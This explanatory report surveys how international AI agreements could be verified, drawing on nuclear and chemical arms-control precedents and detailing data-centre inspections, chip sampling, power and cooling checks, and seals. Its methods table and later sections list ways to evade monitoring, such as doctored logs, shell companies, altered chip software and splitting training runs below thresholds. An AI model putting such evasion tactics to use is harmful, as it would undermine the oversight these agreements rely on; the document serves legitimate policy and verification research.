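# On-site inspection, access to code and access to data centres as ways to verify AI agreements

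## What does it mean to verify an AI agreement?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is complying with it. The term comes from arms control, where the United States and Russia have used satellites, exchanges of data and visits to each other's missile bases to check compliance with nuclear treaties. In AI, verification covers limits that states may accept on how they, or companies on their territory, develop and use the technology. It also covers promises that companies make themselves, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

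AI agreements between states are still few and modest. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Researchers are already studying verification because they expect stronger agreements to depend on it. If a state restrains its own AI industry but cannot see whether its rival is doing the same, it risks falling behind without getting any restraint in return. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each has reason to defect.

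### Monitoring, evaluation and enforcement

*Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides verification into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the data, and judging from both whether a party complies. Monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of a new data centre, but concluding that the owner has broken a rule requires the other two phases.

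That last judgement is political. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for the US Congress, describes verification as "almost always a matter of judgment", because the data stay partly ambiguous and leaders have to decide which ambiguities matter. According to the guide, the United States has deemed a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if small or harmless breaches might go undetected.

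The Congressional Research Service uses the word "evaluation" for this judgement of compliance, but AI researchers use it to mean a test of what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. These tests can supply evidence for verification only where the rule concerns the model's abilities or behaviour.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) places verification between declaration and enforcement. A party first declares its sites, chips or computations, and others check that declaration. Penalties or countermeasures may follow a breach. Verification and enforcement can overlap, because a chip that blocks forbidden computations both checks compliance with the rule and enforces it.

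Writers also differ on how hostile they assume the party being checked to be. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as being able to attest to another party's actions. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) use it to mean detecting non-compliance by a party that is trying to hide it, before the cheat gains a meaningful lead. A company eager to show its good conduct will help its checkers find the evidence, but a state with a secret project will not, so a method that works well on the company may fail on the state.

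### What there is to check

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training is the computation that sets them. A program runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole process is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Training is expensive, but anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it. Developers therefore guard the weights closely, and any inspection that could expose them is sensitive.

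Both training and inference need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A data centre houses the chips, often many thousands of them, along with the network that links them and their power and cooling systems.

Chips are easier to check than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms leave little physical trace and are easy to copy, while large-scale compute is bulky, countable and hard to do without. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, also makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But counting chips shows only how much computing is possible, not what it is used for, because the same machines can train a model, serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI,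 estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models.

### Rules and the access they call for

The simplest rule to write down is a cap on the number of FLOP anyone may use in a training run. To verify compliance, inspectors have to show that nobody exceeded the cap. They need records or measurements from known data centres that are good enough to show that no combination of jobs added up to a forbidden run, and they need outside observation to look for data centres they do not know about.

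Advance declaration requires the same measurements but permits the run. A developer announces a large run before starting it, and checkers compare what the chips do with what the developer announced. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company renting out the compute confirms the notice before it lets the developer use the machines.

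A pause on training is harder to verify in one respect. Unless the agreement also requires the chips to be switched off, they will keep running finished models for customers, so verifiers have to distinguish training from inference in a busy data centre. This requires continuous on-site monitoring or access to the code that the chips run, because an annual visit would show little.

Bans on certain uses concern inference, and sometimes very little of it. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. To check such a promise, an outsider would have to see how a weapon or command system uses its model, and armed forces are least likely to give that kind of access. Harack and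 colleagues rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today, and only to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. By contrast, they think states could verify rules on computations in data centres after the same five years, though not yet.

A company's promised safety practices leave almost no trace outside the company. If a developer promises to run particular tests, or to hold back a model that fails them, the evidence is in its code, its training records and the memories of its staff. Verifiers therefore need documents, interviews and some access to the model itself. The longest-lasting form of this access is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company much as an employee does.

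In all five cases, verification can show only that a party followed the rule as written. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a run stayed below some number of operations does not show whether the number was well chosen. If better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, the danger that a cap was meant to limit can grow even if every party complies.

### An early map of the methods

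Wasil and colleagues wrote one of the first overviews of how states might verify compliance with an AI agreement. They considered two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, and sorted ten verification methods into three groups by whose cooperation each requires. Methods in the first group, which arms controllers call national technical means, need no cooperation from the suspected state. Those in the second need that state to let inspectors in, and those in the third need an agreement that brings in the makers of advanced chips.

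| Group | Method | What it could reveal | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | Remote sensing | Heat and cooling equipment at a large data centre | Underground sites; dumping heat into a body of water |
| | Whistleblowers | Secret sites or projects | Strict secrecy; a very small team |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use that points to large clusters of chips | A data centre inside a power plant |
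| | Customs data | Chip imports beyond the needs of declared sites | Home-made or older chips |
| | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |
| Access by consent | Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, activity logs, tampering | Hidden hardware; doctored logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant can make, and of what kind | Hidden production capacity |
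| | AI developer inspections | Unlicensed code, missing safeguards, staff concerns | Hidden code; work at an unregistered organisation |
| Rules built into hardware | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Altered chips; false locations |
| | Chip-based reporting | Use of chips beyond agreed limits | Altered chip software; training spread over many sites |

The groups in the table overlap. Wasil and colleagues think a visit to a data centre could probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept activity logs, which depends on how the hardware is designed. Without logs, inspectors would mostly learn what equipment is there. Chips already in use also lack the third group's tracking and reporting functions, so a scheme that relied on these functions would have to retrofit or retire those chips. Wasil and colleagues did not intend the list to be complete, and they left the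 detection of forbidden inference to later work.

Later classifications fill some of the gaps. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance alone: security features on the chip, network taps that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their scheme covers large-scale inference as well as training. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, instead divides approaches into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

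These schemes include on-site access partly because much of the technology is unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. For example, chips that report their own location still need better protection against tampering. Inspectors could instead count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leave, and they could start at once if the host let them in.

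### Checks within a state and checks between rivals

Most writers on the subject borrow from nuclear inspection, but *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) objects that they tend to treat two different practices as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does what the paper calls intra-state verification, checking that nobody diverts material from a country's civilian nuclear programme to weapons. Arms control treaties involve inter-state verification, in which governments check each other under a protocol they have negotiated. Some of these treaties limit missiles, for example, while others ban bomb tests. Some have allowed very close inspection, and others rely on remote sensors.

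For AI, the distinction determines who inspects whom and what a finding means. An international agency that checks whether a country's commercial data centres are used only for civilian work resembles the IAEA. Two governments seeking assurance about each other's most advanced projects are in the position of arms controllers, and each will worry about what the other learns in the process. Panda and McKeon add that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI.

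Company commitments don't fit neatly into either model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools and includes voluntary promises among the things verification should cover. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. Krawec gives a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low feasibility rating, because no central body has the power to demand one.

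### A worked example: declaring large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a hypothetical agreement specific enough to test the methods against. The United States and China each promise to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Neither may carry out such a run without declaring it and opening it to monitoring. The agreement gives each side warning of the other's large runs but does not limit their size, so both can keep building larger models.

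Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found discrepancies, it would ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley assumes that both governments value the warning this system would provide. A country that expected its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to sign.

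The checks are of both kinds that Panda and McKeon describe, because the bargain is between rivals but the records come mostly from companies inside each country. The secretariat also has two jobs, which Baker and colleagues separate. It has to confirm that declared computations are what the declarer claims, and that there are no undeclared ones in known or hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so thorough inspection of declared sites is worth little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

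To estimate the size of a run that must be declared, suppose for illustration that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That speed is 40 percent of the chip's top speed of 10^15 operations per second.

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
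- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

So the run occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the hardware alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A project of that size is hard to overlook, though it is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would occupy about 145,000 of these chips for 100 days.

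The rule sets a total in chip-days, which a developer can divide between chips and time in different ways. About 8,000 chips would complete the same run in a year, and 290,000 would finish it in ten days. A slow run needs a smaller building, which is easier to hide, but inspectors have longer to find it. If a request for access took two weeks to settle, inspectors would arrive too late to see a ten-day run in progress, and the secretariat would have to rely on stored records.

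The threshold also loses its meaning quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. As chips become faster and more plentiful, more developers can reach 10^26 FLOP, and the governments would have to choose between raising the threshold and monitoring many more runs.

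## What do nuclear and chemical inspections teach?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements borrow from arms control, where governments have negotiated over inspections since the 1950s, with mixed results. Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy a whole class of missiles, but other inspectors regularly visited Iraq while it secretly came close to building a nuclear bomb. In other cases, governments wanted a ban but could not agree on any inspections to verify it.

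### The test-ban talks of 1963

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a treaty to end all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

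Both sides repeatedly changed the number of inspections they proposed. According to Time's chronology of the talks, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963. Moscow offered three, withdrew the offer in 1961, and later said it might accept two or three. A misunderstanding made matters worse. The US negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets believed he had offered two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept that offer.

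Scientists from both countries proposed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", as another means of control. Kennedy replied that his scientists would need many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind. Kennedy's science adviser also warned that the stations could not replace visits, because scientists knew so little about earthquakes in the Soviet Union.

Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that no seismologist had calculated either. When the last round of talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused inspections altogether. In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. An AI agreement could shrink in the same way, covering only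 the giant data centres that satellites can see.

Remote sensing has since improved greatly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a worldwide network of about 300 stations that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions. The network operates even though the treaty it was designed for, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, is still not in force. Baker knows of no clear violation of any test-ban treaty that has taken effect.

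### Resident inspectors at two missile plants

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American teams began with 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections. Together they recorded 7,681 items, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other country watched (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*).

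It was harder to show that neither side was building more of the banned missiles. A plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which was legal and looked much the same from outside. The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They could not go inside. In exchange, up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

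American inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres. Inspectors stopped and measured every vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. They could use an X-ray scanner to find the length of the stage inside, and eight times a year they could pick a missile and have its canister opened. They learned whether the missile was legal but very little else about it. The Soviet inspectors in Utah used simpler tools. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they had four television cameras to the Americans' 28 and measured vehicles with a striped pole.

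Even so, the scanner caused a serious dispute. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that defined almost every step of the inspections. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, but Soviet officials did not yet accept that the scanner was ready. The car stood in the American compound for eight days. The Soviets then removed it without a scan, though they opened the canister for the inspectors. They sent out two more cars the same day. The US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant working out new operating procedures. The scanner was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

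American monitors stayed on at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, but the two countries left resident monitoring out of the New START treaty of 2010. Baker cites the chief US negotiator as saying that it had been expensive and not very useful.

INF inspections ended in 2001, and Russia later broke the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how US intelligence pieced together the violation. Russia secretly began developing a cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. It tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a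 banned weapon. An AI developer could similarly try dividing a large training run into jobs that each stay below a threshold.

The United States raised the breach with Russia in 2013 and published its finding in 2014. Russia denied it throughout, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019. Intelligence had detected the breach, but the United States had no way to make Russia reverse it.

### IAEA safeguards and the failure in Iraq

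The IAEA's basic arrangement with countries that have no nuclear weapons is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a country declares all its nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors then visit to count, weigh and sample it. They come every month, every three months or once a year, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched it. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

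The agency's target is to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Some critics think a bomb needs far less. For the most sensitive material the agency wants at least a 90 percent chance of detection. Random sampling makes this affordable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans of plutonium and a thief needs 8 kilograms:

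- If the thief takes 160 grams from each of 50 cans, one can in twenty is slightly short. An inspector who measures 45 random cans precisely has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is about 0.95^45 ≈ 0.10.
- If the thief takes 1.6 kilograms from each of five cans, the same sample will miss them all about four times in five. But so much is missing from each can that a quick weighing of the whole store would reveal it.

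Inspectors therefore combine rough checks of many containers with precise checks of a few.

All this applies only to material that the state has declared. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons at secret facilities while the agency was inspecting the declared ones. The agency missed this because its agreements covered the peaceful use of material at known sites and gave it very little power to look anywhere else.

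Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can accept in addition to the first. It requires the state to report more of its nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit the reported sites at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces to collect particles of nuclear material. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions in another way.

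More than half of the states concerned had adopted the protocol when Baker wrote, but many had not. Even with these powers, the agency relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Baker argues that the services also need the agency, because other governments may not believe an accusation based on one country's secret sources.

Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, or of the inspections under the INF and START treaties. This record is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under these systems and any successful cheating would not appear in it.

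### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for how AI companies might be inspected, because it involves extensive inspection of private industry. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses in plastics, inks or pesticides. Companies report what they make to their governments, which pass the information on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and they visit a selection of plants to check the declarations. Before the Covid-19 pandemic they made about 240 of these visits a year. The OPCW also supervised the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members had declared, finishing in 2023.

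The convention's stronger tool for suspected cheating is the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever requested one, even after OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons since the country joined in 2013. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such powers tend to go unused when a major state backs the violator.

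A state that requests a challenge inspection also has to accuse another government openly, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The IAEA's short-notice visits avoid this problem because the agency itself decides when to ask for them.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits would put companies' trade secrets and the country's biological defence work at risk, and would still not catch a determined cheat, since a small laboratory can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment. AI companies and armed forces have similar secrets to protect, and searching a company's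 code could expose more of them than taking measurements at a factory gate.

### Patterns across 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns by comparing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their analysis, published in June 2026, came out of a two-day research event at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, and used the centre's database. They separated treaties between two parties from those among many, and sorted the inspectors into three kinds: the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty creates, and an existing organisation that takes on the job.

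In two-party treaties, the states inspect each other in 95 percent of cases and use inspectors from an organisation in 4.9 percent. Treaties among many states use an organisation's inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. A hundred governments would struggle to arrange visits to each other's sites the way two governments can. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

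These organisations also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as a backup.

The figures show what negotiators chose but don't measure how well it worked. The treaties are not independent cases, because the same few governments often copied arrangements from one treaty to the next. Remote monitoring may be common among standing organisations partly because the IAEA and the test-ban body deal with things that sensors detect well. Cameras can show that nobody has opened a container of uranium, but they can't show what a chip is computing.

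In the data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as spy satellites, come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. A treaty between the United States and China could draw on these precedents, while a treaty with many members would be the first in the data to include such clauses.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have pointed to the IAEA as a model. Several specialists in nuclear policy dislike such comparisons. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation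 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too much from nuclear technology to share its rules.

Critics of the nuclear analogy mainly object to using nuclear history as a guide to AI policy as a whole. Verification is narrower, and Panda and McKeon count it among the areas where the nuclear experience does offer useful guidance. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what outsiders can observe and what secrets they might learn while inspecting. But some nuclear treaties rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and rivals in AI may see no such balance.

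Much of what inspectors check is already dual-use, so dual use is a weaker objection to inspecting AI than it may seem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is why the IAEA visits civilian plants.

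The larger difference is in the evidence inspectors can find. They can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and if someone takes plutonium from a can, it stays missing until someone replaces it. A chip that ran a forbidden training job last month looks the same as one that did not, so inspectors would depend on its logs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that trained experts can check nuclear measurements independently against objective standards, while no comparable test shows in advance what harm an AI system might do. The lack of such a test is a problem for an agreement that limits dangerous abilities, but not for one that limits the amount of computing.

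In other respects, AI agreements are easier to verify. Eight kilograms of plutonium would fit in a coffee mug, while the training run in the earlier example needed about 29,000 chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track the chips from the factory, much as they track nuclear fuel. These advantages apply to the hardware but not to the weights it produces.

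Baker makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear verification. The paper considers rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into those chips. It takes the likely objections in turn and asks whether states have accepted something as bad or worse before:

- **Secrecy.** Almost all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the two superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. They also accepted foreign inspectors close to sensitive equipment.
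- **Cost.** Baker's rough estimate is that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than about what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA spent around $150 million on verification in 2022.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they opened up their long-range ones.

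Baker concludes from this that verifying such rules would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, if states prepare for it. Much depends on that preparation, because somebody first has to develop a secure and affordable way of checking chips without exposing the data on them, and no arms control treaty provides a finished design for this. Baker also acknowledges that governments have probably been less willing to bear the costs for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this could change as the dangers become more pressing.

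Baker advises starting with a modest system and expanding it, as happened with nuclear safeguards, but there may be less time to do this with AI. Those safeguards had been running for decades before their gaps became clear in Iraq, and the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes in cycles of six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods while still trying out the first version.

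## What can inspectors establish by visiting a data centre?

No AI agreement yet sends inspectors into data centres, so procedures for a visit exist only in proposals. Some of the most specific rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far less than leading developers use today, to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. A milder agreement between states could use the same inspection rules, as could a national regulator checking what companies report.

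Suppose a company declares a data centre with 30,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, housed in 3,750 servers of eight chips each. The chips could complete the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in about 100 days.

### Declaration and arrival

Under the draft treaty, each government has 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The list gives each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government updates it at least every 90 days and announces any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, so that inspectors can watch. Broken chips stay on the list until officials certify their destruction, because otherwise an owner could write off working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. Inspectors would also want the owner to declare the site's power supply and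 cooling, so that they could compare these with the chips.

A declaration is useful because it commits the owner to details that inspectors can disprove. If a listed chip is missing, the owner has to explain why. But a declaration alone is no substitute for outside oversight, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out about self-reporting by AI developers.

The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. It also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country for suspected violations. The host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. A day is too short to remove 3,750 servers from a building unseen, but long enough to stop a program or delete files. Inspections at such short notice are therefore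 much more reliable for counting chips than for establishing how they were used.

One weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs unanimous approval from an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's executive council stops it.

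### Counting and identifying the chips

Inspectors can quickly confirm that the building is a data centre of roughly the declared size, because server racks and cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else. They can walk the aisles and count the servers. To find out whether each server holds eight H100s with the declared serial numbers, they have to examine the chips themselves. Checking all 30,000 would take a long time, so they check a sample.

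Shavit (2023) introduced the idea of sampling chips to verify AI rules in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The inspector picks chips at random from the owner's list and checks each one in three ways. A matching serial number indicates that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The chip's activity log, if it keeps one, contains evidence of what it computed. Examining the hardware shows whether anyone has tampered with the logging.

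Inspectors can calculate their chance of catching a cheat in the same way as for the cans of plutonium. If a fraction f of the chips is missing or of a different type than declared, n randomly chosen chips all match the declaration with probability (1 − f)^n. The inspectors therefore find at least one discrepancy with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

- If the company has moved 300 of its 30,000 chips to a secret site, f is 1 percent. A sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent chance of revealing it.
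- If the company has moved only 30 chips, f is 0.1 percent, and the same sample has only a 26 percent chance. The inspectors need about 3,000 chips to get back to 95 percent.

The formula does not include the total number of chips, because a random chip is as likely to be false in a hall of 300,000 as in a hall of 30,000 if the fraction of false chips is the same. Pollsters use samples of similar size for small and large countries for the same reason. But the size of the site does matter if inspectors want to detect a particular number of missing chips. Three hundred chips are 1 percent of the smaller site and 0.1 percent of the larger one, so the larger site would need a sample ten times as big.

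### How a sample can mislead

The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be selected. If the owner keeps all the discrepancies in one hall and can steer inspectors away from it, the chance of detection is zero, however many chips they check elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to draw the serial numbers at random themselves, announce them only on arrival, and reach the chips before anyone can swap them.

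Choosing chips for convenience can weaken an inspection in a similar way. Inspectors can check about 300 chips by opening 300 servers and checking one chip in each, or more quickly by opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each. But if the company removed whole servers, the chips in a server are either all present or all missing, so the quicker method in effect makes only 38 draws. The chance of finding a 1 percent discrepancy then falls from 95 to 32 percent.

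A false chip may also pass the check. If half of them do, checking 300 chips gives a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95, and inspectors need to check about 600 to get back to 95 percent. If false chips always pass, no sample will reveal them. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is a stronger form of identification, because it can be used to verify the chip's identity without being revealed. H100s already have such a key, but it is unclear whether a state that possesses the chip could extract it.

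Checking a sample of chips from the owner's list can reveal that a listed chip is missing, but not that the owner left a chip off the list. To find unlisted chips, inspectors also have to choose places in the racks at random and check whether the chips there are on the list. They need access to the whole building for this, including rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

### Comparing the count with sales, power and cooling

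Outside records can expose a false declaration even when every listed chip is in its place. The draft treaty would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and have foreign inspectors check samples. If the records show that the company bought 33,000 chips and it declares 30,000, it has to account for the other 3,000. This works poorly for smuggled chips, because their sales records end with a false buyer. The draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

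Electricity use provides a rougher check. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the 30,000 in the example should draw about 39. If the site uses 60 megawatts, something undeclared is probably running there. But if the inspectors' estimate could be off by 5 percent, or about 2 megawatts, the site could power 1,500 hidden chips within that margin. These would need more than five years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in the example. If ten sites each hid as many and trained a model together, they could finish in a little over six months.

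The comparison is less reliable when a building mixes old and new chips, which differ in efficiency, or also houses ordinary computers. The draft treaty therefore calls for governments to avoid putting AI chips in the same buildings as unrelated machines, although, according to the draft, this might not be worth the inconvenience.

Cooling capacity sets a similar upper limit on computing, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A cooling system that can remove only 40 megawatts of heat cannot support 60 megawatts of computing for long. Spare cooling capacity is weaker evidence, since the owner may be planning to expand.

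### Seals, cameras and return visits

These checks describe the site only on the day of the visit, so an owner could bring in borrowed chips beforehand and send them away afterwards. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose cameras aimed at the racks and joint monitoring of the exits, much as the United States monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk. The cameras would show whether anyone added or removed chips or changed the cables between them.

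Inspectors can also put numbered seals on the servers, as the IAEA does on containers of nuclear material. A broken seal shows that someone opened the server, though not what they did inside. Shavit expects most physical attacks on a chip's security features to leave damage that the next inspector would notice, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

On return visits, inspectors check the seals and any gaps in the camera footage, and draw a new sample of chips. If 30 of the 30,000 chips are permanently missing, one visit with a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of revealing it, and ten such visits have a combined chance of 95 percent. At one visit every three months, however, the tenth comes more than two years after the first, and by then whoever has the missing chips may have finished the work they wanted them for.

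### Sampling to catch a forbidden training run

Shavit wanted sampling to reveal forbidden training as well as missing chips. In this design, each chip would record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip could require the owner to show which training run it came from, so inspectors would only need to sample one of the chips used in the run.

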